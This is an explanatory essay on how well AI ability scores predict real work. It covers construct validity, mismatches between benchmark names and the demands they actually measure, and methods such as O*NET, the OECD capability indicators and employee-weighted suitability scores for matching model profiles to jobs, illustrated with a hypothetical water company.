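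Specialists in psychological testing have mostly held that a score is of little use outside the test unless one knows what it measures. Many machine-learning researchers would accept a score without knowing this, as long as predictions based on it keep proving correct. Others doubt that concepts such as logical reasoning, which people developed to describe one another, fit AI systems at all.

### From a test to work outside it

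Suppose a supplier tells the company that its model scored 85% on a test of reasoning, and the company wants help in deciding whether to cancel a bereaved customer's debt. A clerk reasons when making that decision, but the company can't tell from the word "reasoning" whether the test covered that kind of reasoning, or how much of it the decision requires. It can learn more from the test designers' definition. If they define reasoning as drawing conclusions from stated rules, the clerk can see that the debt decision involves two or three simple rules and a lot of judgement about the family's circumstances, so the 85% is weak evidence of how well the model would handle it.

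Psychologists call the concept behind a test its construct. Construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports reading the scores as a measure of that concept. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave the classic account of it in 1955. Because nobody can check an anxiety test against the true amount of anxiety, they proposed checking it against a theory. If anxiety is what psychologists think it is, scores should rise before an exam, fall after a sedative and correlate with pulse rate. Cronbach and Meehl called a set of expected relationships like this a nomological network. When one of the relationships doesn't appear, the test may not measure anxiety, the theory may be wrong or the experiment may have been faulty, and the missing relationship alone doesn't show which.

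One can draw up such a network for AI systems. If the knowledge scales measure stored facts, larger models should reach higher levels, because they can store more. If the scales for quantitative and logical reasoning measure what their names suggest, reasoning models should do better on those. Zhou and colleagues found both patterns. They were somewhat surprised to find that reasoning models also had higher levels in mind modelling and social cognition. Perhaps working through a problem step by step helps a model understand people. Or perhaps written questions about people are partly logic puzzles, as the Sally–Anne task arguably is. If so, the scale would overstate how well the model copes with an upset customer.

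The scores fit both explanations. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from the Stanford AIMS Lab, describes the general problem that observational data can't single out one network. It therefore treats validation as gathering evidence for an interpretation, which no single statistic can settle.

In 1983 Susan Embretson distinguished "construct representation", the steps, strategies and knowledge needed to answer a test question, from "nomothetic span", the correlations between the test's scores and other measures. A vocabulary question only requires a pupil to remember what a word means, but the scores may also predict marks in physics, because pupils who read a lot tend to do well at school generally. A headteacher could use that correlation for years without asking where it comes from. Applying it to a language model would be risky, because the model may know every word in the dictionary and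 still be unable to solve a physics problem. The factors that researchers extract from tables of scores rest on correlations of this kind, whereas rubrics describe what a question requires.

Michael Kane, another specialist in testing, treats any use of a score as an argument with several steps, each of which needs its own evidence. In a driving test, the marks have to reflect what the learner did in the car. They also have to indicate how the learner would have done on other test routes (generalisation, in Kane's terms) and how the learner will drive at night in the rain (extrapolation). Testing the learner on more routes would strengthen the generalisation but do almost nothing for the extrapolation. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) makes a related distinction for AI between measurement, such as finding that a system solves 15 of 20 olympiad problems, and evaluation, which is working out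 what that result means in context.

The 16,108 test questions give the water company a fairly precise estimate of the model's ability levels, but extrapolating from those levels to complaints needs separate evidence. According to Kane, that evidence can come from comparing what the test and the real work require, or from comparing test scores with results on the real work. A company that hasn't yet tried the model has no results, so it has to compare requirements, and it can't do that without some idea of what each scale measures.

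### Labels that mislead

The names of benchmarks may not be a reliable basis for the comparison. Zhou and colleagues checked 14 benchmarks by translating what the designers claim to measure into their own scales, then comparing those claims with the demands that met their conditions on average level and spread. The ADeLe Team expressed the agreement as a percentage, dividing the number of demands that were both claimed and found by the number that were claimed, found or both. For OmniMath, the designers claimed four demands and the ratings showed four. Two of these were the same, so there were six different demands in total and the agreement was 2/6, or 33%.

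| Benchmark | Designers' claim | Demands found | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciBench | Scientific problem-solving | Knowledge of applied and natural sciences | 40% |
| OmniMath | Olympiad mathematics | Abstraction, logical reasoning, attention, identifying relevant information | 33% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | Knowledge of applied sciences | 17% |
| LSAT | Analytical and logical reasoning, reading comprehension | Everyday knowledge, knowledge of social sciences | 0% |
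| Reasoning | Spatial and logical reasoning | Abstraction, identifying relevant information | 0% |
| TimeQA | Reasoning about when events happened | Everyday knowledge | 0% |

SciBench had the highest figure, 40%, and nine of the 14 benchmarks got 0%. The LSAT, Civil Service Examination and Reasoning benchmarks are all meant to test logical reasoning, but GPT-4o scored 82%, 74% and 48% on them. A buyer who relied on the benchmarks' names couldn't tell from these scores whether GPT-4o reasons well.

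The zeros make the benchmarks look worse than they are. A benchmark of only level 4 logic puzzles would fail the condition on spread, even though it would separate strong reasoners from weak ones. A benchmark with a 0% can't show on its own the level at which a system starts to fail, but its questions may still require the claimed ability. The translation also involved judgement, since a claim like "problem-solving" has no obvious counterpart among the 18 scales.

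An ability's name is a poor guide to what its score measures, and many benchmark designers don't define the ability clearly. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters*, roughly half of benchmarks test abstract phenomena such as reasoning or harmlessness without a clear, uncontested definition.

### The case for prediction alone

Paul Meehl also made one of the best arguments against relying on understanding. In a 1954 book, published a year before his paper with Cronbach, he reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' forecasts about patients, students or prisoners with forecasts from simple statistical formulas. The formulas nearly always did as well or better, even though the clinicians understood far more about the people concerned.

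The water company likewise wants to know which complaints the model will get wrong. If a column of numbers sorts the complaints well, debating what the numbers mean won't sort them any better. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) takes a similar approach when it defines a capability as a consistent pattern in a model's behaviour across groups of similar test samples. On this definition, one failed question shows very little, because the cause may be ambiguous wording or a grading error, but repeated failures across a group reveal a weak capability without the need for a theory of reasoning or comprehension.

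The ADeLe Team itself leans toward this view at one point. Comparing its scales with a set from the OECD, the team writes that the initial choice of scales is "not that relevant" as long as one builds predictive models and uses them to select the dimensions that matter. This is in tension with the paper in *Nature*, where Zhou and colleagues report that no other taxonomy they tried came close to theirs in predictive or explanatory power.

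Both statements could be true if a crude taxonomy predicts badly but several detailed ones predict about equally well. In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues merged their scales into 11 broader dimensions and lost little predictive power. But they measured this on the same collection of benchmarks, in which many demands rise and fall together. The choice of scales would matter more for a new kind of work that is high in some of those demands and low in others, which is where the company most needs a prediction.

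A larger problem is that the assessor's inputs already depend on a good deal of human understanding. The random forest works without a concept of social cognition, but GPT-4o could rate the questions only because people had written down what social cognition is and what distinguishes level 3 from level 4. The fine-tuned Llama assessor, which had no such descriptions, predicted about as well as the random forest on familiar tasks but worse on unfamiliar benchmarks. This is some evidence that the concepts help with extrapolation, though GPT-4o's better reading comprehension may explain part of the difference.

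The definition based on groups of similar samples has the same dependence, because someone has to decide what counts as similar. The company could group its complaints by length, by tariff or by what the customer wants, and each grouping would define a different set of capabilities for the model. Grouping by length would put a page of thanks in the same group as a page of accusations.

Someone also has to notice when a task falls outside the scales. Suppose a customer asks how a repair van can reach a stopcock behind a hospital while the main road is flooded. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics don't fully cover navigation. A rater would still fill in all 18 levels, and the forest would turn them into a probability, perhaps a high one. A clerk who knows what the scales cover can notice a demand that none of them measures, but a statistical check can't, because it could only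 flag a letter whose combination of levels is rare in the training data.

The clerk only has to recognise what makes one letter harder to deal with than another, and doesn't need a theory of how a language model deals with letters.

### When a machine takes another route

Even a clearly defined ability may be the wrong one for predicting what an AI system can do. Prunty and colleagues write that human programmers, for example, rely heavily on planning and on procedural memory (knowing how to carry out practised steps), whereas AI systems often succeed through statistical pattern matching. If so, a rating of how much planning a program requires may not predict whether an AI system can write it. Asking more experts wouldn't help, because they would all describe how people do the work. Prunty and colleagues conclude that only results from actual use can show where such ratings fail.

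Suppose the company wants two programs. One is a standard scheduling tool, which takes a person a lot of planning to write but has thousands of examples online. The other is a ten-line script in a language used only by an old billing system. An AI system might well do better on the scheduling tool, although someone who looked only at planning demands would predict the opposite.

Researchers can partly meet this objection by adding concepts that suit machines, such as atypicality, which measures how unlikely a system is to have encountered a question before. Atypicality would be low for the scheduling tool and high for the script, so including it corrects the prediction. Prunty and colleagues have no such scale among their eight merged abilities, so the objection is more serious for their profiles than for those of Zhou and colleagues.

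The researchers also disagree about which human concepts to keep. In their preprint, Zhou and colleagues trace the vocabulary of abilities back to folk psychology, the everyday words people use to explain and predict each other's behaviour. They consider reasoning and comprehension meaningful for machines, but not working memory or processing speed. Prunty and colleagues include working memory, although three of the five also worked on the preprint.

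In 2025, Marina Mancoridis and colleagues described a sharper mismatch, which they called "Potemkin understanding". Exams for people can be short because a person who explains a concept correctly can nearly always use it too. The researchers found that this doesn't hold for language models. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, and then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. Across literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases, the models they tested gave correct definitions about 94% of the time but made many more mistakes when they had to recognise or produce examples. Current models may do much better. Still, defining a concept and giving an example of it may be equally hard for people but not for a model.

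To predict success, however, the levels only have to rank tasks roughly by how difficult they are for the model, even if they don't describe how it solves them. The characteristic curves test this directly, and on most scales the models succeeded less often as the rated demand rose. Human-based ratings work for a model where its curve is steep, whatever happens inside it, but the company has less reason to trust them where the curve is flat, as for knowledge of the social sciences. A curve that is steep for exam questions could still be flat for complaints.

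### What it takes for a model to be able to do something

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose a definition that allows for other routes. A model can do something if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". In their sense, a model tries to add two numbers if adding is the best explanation of its output. They don't assume that models have intentions.

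They suggest a test of this. A change to the input should change the output if it matters for the task, and should not if it doesn't. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is right, but only by coincidence. If the user changes 23 to 24, the model still answers 57, so it wasn't adding.

The same thing happens by accident in real tests. Harding and Sharadin recount that BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. But it largely relied on shortcuts, such as accepting a conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance dropped when researchers wrote sentences for which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

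Someone who relies on a shortcut can still have an ability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man who separates genuine Ming vases from forgeries by treating the worn ones as forgeries. If the forgeries in front of him happen to be worn, he can't detect forgeries. But if his rule of thumb worked for every vase, they would be willing to say he can. They also allow for an ability limited to one setting. A man who has memorised every vase that a particular auctioneer sells can detect forgeries there, although he would fail elsewhere.

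The company could apply the test to a complaint about a double charge. Changing the amount from £40 to £60 should change the refund, but rewriting the letter in an angrier tone should not. A model that passes the test on many letters is responding to the right features, even if it processes a bill quite differently from the way a clerk does. A model that has only memorised the usual answers might also be good enough until the company introduces a new tariff.

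The definition is less suited to deciding whether to use a model, because it leaves out the cases in which the model doesn't try. Suppose a company's model gets 200 customer complaints, changes the subject in 40 of them and handles 144 of the other 160 well. It succeeds in 90% of the cases it tries, but only 72% of the customers get a good answer. The company should use the second figure, which counts all 200 complaints. Harding and Sharadin do warn against claiming an ability when a model tries on only a narrow range of inputs.

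Testers should also specify what they are testing. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), which builds on Harding and Sharadin's account, lists the details to give, including the system's version, settings, tools and any limits on computation. Tools matter because they can make up for a missing ability. Prunty and colleagues point out that a program that tracks things in the background in effect supplies object permanence. An ability level measured on the model alone could therefore be too low for the model with its tools.

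### How well do people guess?

Most organisations have neither rubrics nor an assessor, so someone tries a model on a few questions and guesses what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied these guesses by asking people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showing them how a model had answered a different question, and letting them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such responses on questions from 79 tasks.

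For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, they followed fairly consistent patterns. A wrong answer about chemistry, for instance, was likely to affect their expectations about a question on metabolism. These habits make sense for judging people but often led to wrong expectations about models. Llama-2, a model from 2023, calculated an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic. It also correctly tracked football players swapping positions in one puzzle but not in an almost identical one.

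Vafa and colleagues argue that a more capable model can do worse in use when people overestimate what else it can do. Suppose one model handles only double charges, while another handles double charges and complex leak disputes but fails on tariff changes. The company sees the second model settle a leak dispute, assumes it can also handle tariff changes because they seem easier, and gives it 100 complaints of each kind. It gets all 100 tariff complaints wrong. The first model gets none wrong because the company trusts it only with double charges, even though the second can do everything the first can.

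The evidence that this happened with real models is weaker. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to imitate people's revisions and compared the resulting expectations with the answers of eight models. They gave each model a score:

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the expected chance of success, and α is the weight on the model's mistakes. They averaged this over pairs of questions and divided by the highest possible value. With α = 1, which suits a user who needs 50% confidence, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models, at 0.569. With α = 99, which suits a user who needs 99% confidence, GPT-4 had the worst score, at 0.379, and a much smaller model called Alpaca had the best, at 0.392.

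Because mistakes carry so much weight, the score is almost entirely people's average doubt about the questions the model gets wrong. People gave GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance of success on the questions it failed, and Alpaca roughly 61%. With 500 sampled pairs, that gap of one percentage point could be random. The score also doesn't reflect how many questions each model fails, and GPT-4 could answer more of them. More worryingly, people expected success on most of the questions that any of these models got wrong.

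All eight models are long out of date, and a current one would answer most of the survey's questions correctly. In another study of models from that period, published in *Nature* later in 2024, Lexin Zhou and a different group of colleagues found a little more support for human intuition. Questions that people considered harder were also harder for the models on average. But the researchers found no level of difficulty low enough for the models to be fully reliable. An experienced clerk's sense of which complaints are hard is therefore useful for ranking them, but it won't identify a group that the model can safely handle unchecked.

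These results also show the limits of understanding an ability. The people in the survey knew what arithmetic and economics are, but they wrongly assumed that abilities are correlated in a model as they are in a person. A rubric helps because the rater has to judge each demand separately, without guessing how well the model will do.

### An experiment that could decide

To test the three views against each other, researchers could choose ten AI systems and several kinds of real work, such as complaints, invoices and repair schedules, that resemble nothing in the test collection. They would record predictions from four methods before any system tried the work. All four methods would use the same language model to read the tasks and would learn from the same past results.

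| Method | How it describes a task |
|---|---|
| Full rubrics | Levels on 18 human abilities, with definitions and examples |
| Names only | Levels on the same 18 abilities, with no definitions |
| Learned features | 18 unnamed numbers, chosen because they predicted past success |
| Machine rubrics | Levels on 18 difficulties identified from AI systems' past failures |

If full rubrics predicted better than names alone, the definitions would be helping. If learned features predicted just as well as full rubrics, prediction would not require understanding. If machine rubrics did best, human concepts would be poorly suited to prediction. The researchers should also change the work halfway through, for example by introducing a new tariff, because a method that relies on accidental patterns could do well until the change.

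The experiment would have to be large. With 200 complaints, 40 of them handled badly, an AUROC of 0.75 would have a margin of error of roughly 0.08 or 0.09, which would hide most plausible differences between the methods. With 2,000 complaints and the same failure rate, the margin would be about 0.03.

Published experiments seem to cover only parts of this design. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) describes an early one, in which researchers trained BERT 100 times on Amazon reviews, changing only the random starting point. The resulting 100 models were about equally accurate at judging whether a review was positive. The researchers then tested the models on eight narrower capabilities and used the results, together with overall accuracy, to predict how well each model would do on reviews from other domains. The capability results were a strong signal. This supports measuring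 more than overall accuracy, but to show that the concepts mattered, the experiment would also need to find that results on eight arbitrary groups of reviews predicted less well.

Zhou and colleagues came closer by comparing rubrics with text-based assessors and with other taxonomies on held-out benchmarks. But their text-based assessors used weaker language models than the one that applied the rubrics, and all the tasks were benchmark questions. The company could run a small test on its own trial complaints. One language model would rate each complaint twice, once with the full rubrics and once with only the names of the abilities, and the company would check which ratings better separate the good replies from the bad. With a hundred complaints, it could detect only a large difference, but if the names alone did as well, it could skip writing rubrics for its other work.

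## Can AI ability levels be matched to whole jobs?

A clerk in the water company's billing office answers complaints, checks invoices, corrects accounts and decides when to pass a case to someone more senior. Rating hundreds of instances of each duty would take weeks, so a manager might prefer to compare the model's ability profile with a description of the whole job. Personnel psychologists have made similar comparisons for people since the 1950s, and economists now make them for AI systems across hundreds of occupations.

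### Predicting success from the parts of a job

Employers normally check a hiring test by giving it to many people and later calculating the correlation between their scores and their job performance. This correlation is called the test's validity coefficient. A firm with four cashiers has too few people to calculate a meaningful one.

In 1952 the American psychologist Charles Lawshe proposed a solution for such firms and called it synthetic validity. Psychologists first break jobs down into components, such as handling money or dealing with customers. They then use data from many workplaces to find which tests predict success at each component. Finally, they combine the results for the components that make up the new job. If an arithmetic test predicts accurate cash handling elsewhere and a verbal test predicts how well people deal with customers, the firm can use both tests for its cashiers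 without studying any cashiers first.

Ernest McCormick and colleagues developed a statistical version called job component validity, based on a questionnaire that describes any job using nearly 200 elements. The job descriptions predicted the average test scores of people in each job fairly well, particularly for tests of cognitive ability, but predicted the tests' validity coefficients much less well.

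Using average scores assumes that people drift towards jobs that suit their abilities. If bookkeepers score high in arithmetic, then bookkeeping presumably requires arithmetic. The assumption is plausible for people, although bookkeepers may also be better at arithmetic than the work requires. It doesn't hold for AI systems, because they don't leave jobs that are too hard for them.

In the late 1980s, researchers working for the US Army tested synthetic validity on a large scale. They used judgements about the components of each job to build formulas for predicting soldiers' performance, and these formulas did nearly as well as ones fitted to results from the job itself. But a formula made for one job often predicted performance in other jobs about as well as in its own. Soldiers who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on the others, so it doesn't matter much which tests a formula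 gives the most weight.

That second result makes the first less encouraging for the water company. The method worked partly because people who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others, so it could have worked even if the analysts had got some components wrong. A language model can be much stronger in one ability than in another, so a wrong description of the job would cause larger errors in predicting its performance.

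### Important abilities and high levels

Edwin Fleishman, another American psychologist, spent decades working out which abilities to list in a job description. The resulting inventory has 52 abilities, from written comprehension to finger dexterity. Raters score a job on a seven-point scale for each ability, with everyday tasks as examples of points along the scale. Zhou and colleagues' AI rubrics work in much the same way. Prunty and colleagues point out that Fleishman's list suits AI less well because so many of its abilities are physical.

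O*NET, the US Department of Labor's occupational database, uses the same 52 abilities to describe about 900 occupations. For each occupation, it rates the importance of each ability from 1 (not important) to 5 (extremely important) and the level needed from 0 to 7. For written comprehension, understanding road signs is level 2, an apartment lease is level 4, and a repair manual for missile guidance systems is level 6.

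O*NET uses speaking to explain the difference between a skill's importance and the level a job requires. Speaking is important for both lawyers and paralegals, but lawyers need a higher level of it because they argue cases before judges and juries. Similarly, written comprehension may be the most important ability both for a clerk who sorts letters by subject and for a solicitor who interprets the company's contracts. An AI system that reads at level 4 might be able to sort the letters but fail to interpret the contracts.

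Importance and level ratings are very highly correlated across O*NET's occupations. Some researchers consider one of them nearly redundant, which is reasonable for ranking hundreds of occupations. But when deciding whether a particular AI system can do a particular job, the cases where the two ratings diverge matter most, and only the level rating can be compared with the system's ability level.

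Some early measures of AI's effect on jobs used the level differently, as part of a weight. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans asked people recruited online how closely AI applications, such as image recognition, relate to human abilities. Seamans (2024) summarises the method as connecting 10 applications to 52 abilities and about 800 occupations, with weights from O*NET. In their published formula, an ability's weight is its importance multiplied by its level.

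Suppose AI's relatedness is 0.9 for written comprehension and 0.1 for manual dexterity, and both abilities are equally important in two occupations. A clerk needs level 3 in reading and level 1 in dexterity, so exposure is (3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1)/4, or 0.70. A solicitor needs level 6 in reading and the same dexterity, which gives 0.79. The solicitor's harder reading raises the score, although it makes the work harder for an AI system. This is acceptable if exposure means only that AI will affect an occupation in some way, but you can't tell from the score whether a system reads well enough for the job.

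### From research activity to capability gaps

In 2020 and 2021, Fernando Martínez-Plumed, Songül Tolan and colleagues linked jobs to AI benchmarks through cognitive abilities, connecting 59 general work tasks to 14 abilities and those abilities to 328 benchmarks. This let them estimate AI's relevance to a task even if nobody had built an AI application for it. For example, if answering complaints requires comprehension, progress on any comprehension benchmark counts towards AI's relevance to that task.

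But the values they passed along this chain measured research intensity, or how much attention AI researchers gave to each benchmark. An ability could get a high value if researchers published a great deal on it, whether the best systems had mastered it or were still failing. The framework was therefore better at showing which occupations AI research was aimed at than which ones AI systems could do. Zhou and colleagues later used the list of 14 abilities as the starting point for their scales, which do measure ability levels.

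In 2025, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, moved from measuring activity to measuring levels of ability with its AI Capability Indicators. These are nine scales from 1 to 5: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation, and robotic intelligence. Groups of experts described the levels, reviewed the evidence and judged which levels AI had reached. They put the most advanced language models at about 3 for language, and GPT-4o at 2 for social interaction. In problem solving, language models could take in problems described in everyday words, a level 3 feature, but were closer to level 1 in the kinds of problems they could handle. The OECD settled these ratings in November 2024, and the problem-solving rating in particular is far too low for current models.

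The expert ratings rest on uneven evidence. The language group could draw on thousands of tests, while the social interaction group found relatively few that covered the full complexity of its subject and relied largely on examples of well-known systems. Zhou and colleagues derive an ability level from a curve of successes and failures, whereas the OECD experts judge which level's description fits best.

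The descriptions also combine things that a job may need separately. GPT-4o got only 2 for social interaction, partly because it has no body and no sense of identity, but it needs neither to answer a letter. At the top of the language scale, a system must handle tone and humour and also learn any language from a small amount of data. The OECD's example of a demanding job puts a teaching task at this level, although few teachers could learn languages that way.

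The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* sets out how to compare the indicators with jobs. Experts would first judge what capability levels a representative sample of occupations and tasks require. AI and statistical methods would then extend these judgements to the tens of thousands of tasks in O*NET and its European counterpart. The last step is to calculate the gap between the required level and AI's current level. The paper gives an example, which the OECD calls tentative, of a teacher who has to adapt lessons to pupils' different needs and interests.

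In the simplest calculation, one subtracts AI's level from the required level in each domain, counts any surplus as zero and adds up the results. With 2 as a middle value for problem solving, the teaching task comes out like this:

| Domain | Required level | AI's level in the 2025 ratings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Social interaction | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Problem solving | 4 | 2 | 2 |
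| Total | | | 7 |

In May 2026 the OECD published an exposure measure based on such gaps, intended for questions about work and education over the next five to ten years. The figures in InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (2026), which cover roughly 900 occupations, are as follows:

| Occupational group | Capability gap |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
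| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Education | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

These must be totals across the nine domains, not averages, because the gap on a single five-level scale can't exceed 4. A total doesn't show where the shortfalls are. An occupation with a gap of 4 might be one level short in four domains or four levels short in one. If AI advanced by one level in every domain, the first gap would disappear and the second would still be 3. This is probably why, as InvestmentNews reports, a one-level advance in the cognitive domains would extend exposure beyond clerical work to computing, finance and parts of management.

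### A billing clerk with no gap

Billing clerks are among the occupations that score at or near zero. A manager at the water company has several reasons to be careful about concluding from this score that an AI system can already do the clerk's job.

The indicators describe AI as a whole, so the strengths they record need not belong to the same system. The experts gave GPT-4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO the same level for social interaction, although the robot has a body and the language model is better at social problem solving. For problem solving, they credited specialised planning programs with superhuman results in narrow fields. If a job requires the best of each, AI's levels might match its requirements even though no single system could do it. This matters less for billing than for warehouse work, because a billing clerk works mostly with text and numbers.

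A more serious difficulty is that a job gets a single required level even though its cases differ. Suppose 180 of the company's 200 monthly complaints require level 2 in social interaction, and 20 require level 4 because they involve hardship, bereavement or a long quarrel. If an AI system is at level 2, an analyst who rates the typical complaint will find no gap, although the AI would probably handle 20 complaints badly. An analyst who rates the hardest complaints will find a gap of two levels, although the AI could take over the other 180.

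The OECD describes its indicators as well suited to spotting larger shifts but too broad for evaluating specific AI applications. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, the exposure measure also does not predict automation or job loss, which depend on costs, regulation and how organisations adopt the technology. A ministry could use the measure to decide which workers to offer retraining, but the water company needs a more detailed one.

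Economists have compared exposure scores with what later happened to occupations, but the outcomes they can observe don't tell us much about whether the abilities were matched correctly. A system that does part of a job well can reduce the number of workers needed, or make them productive enough that employers want more of them. *Artificial Intelligence and Employment* extended the measure of Felten, Raj and Seamans to 23 countries and found no clear overall relationship between exposure and employment growth, although higher exposure went with higher growth in occupations with a lot of computer use.

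Adoption is closer to what the company wants to know. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked a representative sample of US workers which tasks they used generative AI for. Exposure scores explained some, but far from all, of the variation in use between tasks and occupations. In most of the occupations and tasks where people used AI, fewer than half of the workers used it. Workers doing nearly the same tasks mostly have access to similar systems, so a gap in the systems' abilities can't be the main reason one uses AI and another doesn't. A direct test would require giving the same systems tasks from occupations with small and large gaps and comparing the success rates.

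### Asking employees what matters

Prunty and colleagues asked employees which abilities were most important in their work, because they thought that few workplaces could rate their tasks with rubrics. They reasoned that employees are good judges of what their own work involves, but not of what an unfamiliar AI system can do. What the work involves also changes more slowly than AI does.

The survey collected 539 questionnaires, 125 from partner companies and 414 from people recruited online. Excluding people who didn't finish, did poorly on a quiz about the abilities or answered too fast left 410. The respondents worked in six broad fields, from warehouses to programming. Each chose the five activities most important to their role from a list of 18, such as checking, researching and building rapport. For each activity, they imagined building a robot helper, picked the five abilities it would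 need most and divided 100 points among those abilities.

The researchers calculated a set of weights for each activity by averaging the points across respondents, counting an ability as zero when someone hadn't picked it. Responses from the companies and from the online sample gave similar weights, with an average correlation of 0.80 for the same activity. The survey therefore measures shared opinion fairly reliably, though that opinion could still be wrong.

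To score a system for an activity, Prunty and colleagues combined these weights with the system's ability profile in a weighted geometric mean. Each ability has a value θ, raised to the power of its weight, and the results are multiplied:

S = θ₁^w₁ × θ₂^w₂ × … × θₙ^wₙ

The weights add up to 1, and the ability levels in the profile are the logarithms of the θs, so the logarithm of S is the weighted average of the levels. If an activity has a weight of 0.6 on language and 0.4 on planning, a system with levels of 5 and 3 gets 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3, or 4.2. Prunty and colleagues call the result a suitability score.

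Averaging the levels lets strong language ability make up for weak planning. But to estimate those levels, the researchers assumed a soft minimum, in which the weakest ability counts most. They treat the two rules as separate choices, one about how systems answer test questions and the other about how a user wants to compare systems. Still, if a weak ability limits success on a test question, it seems likely to limit success at work at least as much. Their general formula for suitability includes the soft minimum as a special case. Applying the version they used for the test questions would lower the score in the example from 4.2 to 3.7.

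### Why the same system came first every time

The researchers scored six systems from Google and OpenAI. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest for all 18 activities, from about 4.1 to 4.6, and Gemini 3 Flash came second each time. The other four, including GPT-4o mini and GPT-5-nano, had lower scores that were close together.

Employees weighted abilities similarly across very different activities. Planning, general knowledge, working memory, language and procedural memory got the most points for nearly every activity. Understanding people got somewhat more weight for interpersonal activities, as did mental simulation for creative ones.

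The six systems also had similar profiles, all strong in knowledge and language and weak in reasoning about actions and objects. They differed most in planning and the control of information. In planning, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a level of 4.25, and the next best system had 2.37. Nearly every activity put a good deal of weight on planning and control, so this lead helped Gemini 3.1 Pro in nearly all of them.

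An example shows how much the weights must change to reverse the order of two systems. System A has levels of 4 in planning and 5 in language, and system B has 2 and 5.5. Because A is two levels ahead in planning and only half a level behind in language, B gets the higher score only if planning has less than 20% of the weight. If the weight on planning varies between 30% and 50% across activities, A will always come first. If A were ahead in both abilities, it would come first whatever the weights.

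Some of the uniformity probably comes from the method. Averaging over many respondents evens out the weights, because one clerk's emphasis on tact offsets another's emphasis on memory. The survey asked about separate abilities, but the researchers had merged the systems' abilities into eight groups. Every ability in a group gets the same level, so shifting weight between two of them doesn't change the score.

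The rankings also depend on which systems were compared. Gemini 3.1 Pro was a leading model when Google released it, while all three OpenAI models were small and cheap. A flagship usually beats small models at most things, so the rankings might have changed more from one activity to the next if all six systems had been flagships from different developers.

Even among these six, the order was less stable below the top. When Prunty and colleagues varied how far strengths could offset weaknesses, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost first place only for administration, and only under an extreme setting. But on average about three of the 15 pairs of systems changed order, and each activity had between three and seven different rankings over the full range of settings. A company that can afford the best system can ignore this, but one choosing between cheaper systems may get a different answer depending on the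 setting, and it has no evidence for which setting is right.

Social activities were the main exception to the fixed order. GPT-4o mini ranked first in the lower group for building rapport, because that activity puts more weight on language and social understanding. This hints that the water company's best system for checking invoices might not be its best for answering upset customers.

US Army researchers found a similar pattern among soldiers. Their formulas for different jobs mostly selected the same people. In both cases, the scores can identify generally strong candidates but are little help in deciding who should get which job.

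### Equal importance, unequal demand

The survey asked how much each ability matters, and never how much of it an activity requires. Suppose the water company asks a clerk about two duties, replying to letters about double charges and settling long leak disputes. For each, the clerk divides the 100 points equally between language and planning. The company's model has a level of 4 in language and 3 in planning. Below, the chance of success comes from the lowest margin, with a slope of 1:

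| Duty | Suitability score | Demand (language, planning) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double charges | 3.5 | 2, 2 | 73% |
| Leak disputes | 3.5 | 4, 5 | 12% |

The score is the same because every respondent has exactly 100 points for each activity, however hard the work is. A clerk who found the leak disputes ten times as difficult could not record this on the questionnaire. In O*NET, by contrast, raters can give a difficult occupation high values for every ability, so its importance ratings carry some information about level.

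Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are for comparing systems and don't give a probability of success. The scores are easy to misread because they are on the same scale as demand levels. A score of 4.1 doesn't show that a system can do every task at level 4, because it is an average over abilities and is based on mostly easy test questions. None of the questions reached level 5 on any of the eight merged abilities, and only a few reached level 4.

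Importance ratings have another weakness when applied to AI, because people seldom notice abilities that every adult has. Respondents rarely picked object permanence, which was the six systems' weakest ability, with an average level of 0.29. That estimate is rather uncertain because the test couldn't cleanly separate object permanence from other abilities. Still, the ability may well matter at work. For instance, someone who plans pipe repairs has to remember that a valve a crew closed in the morning is still closed in the afternoon.

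If keeping track of the valves requires object permanence at level 2, a system at level 0.29 has about a 15% chance of getting it right. But if employees give object permanence one point out of 100, raising the system's level from 0.29 to 4 would increase its suitability score by only 0.04, even though this is the weakness most likely to spoil the repair plan.

Prunty and colleagues also multiply suitability (S) by an importance score, based on how many respondents chose the activity and how highly they ranked it. They use the product to suggest where a company should use AI first. Researching, administration and analysing data have the highest products. For a single strong system, the product depends mostly on importance. Gemini 3.1 Pro's S is only about 1.6 times as high for its best activity as for its worst, while the importance score for problem solving is seven times that for listening.

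A case study of one company with 35 respondents instead plotted importance against the average suitability of the six systems for each activity, and divided the plot at the median of each measure. Communicating and researching fell in the quarter for promising uses, and problem solving fell in the quarter for important work where AI falls short. But about half of the activities will always be above the median on each measure, so the plot would look the same if every system became much better by the same amount, or even if none of them could do any of the work.

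### Job by job or duty by duty

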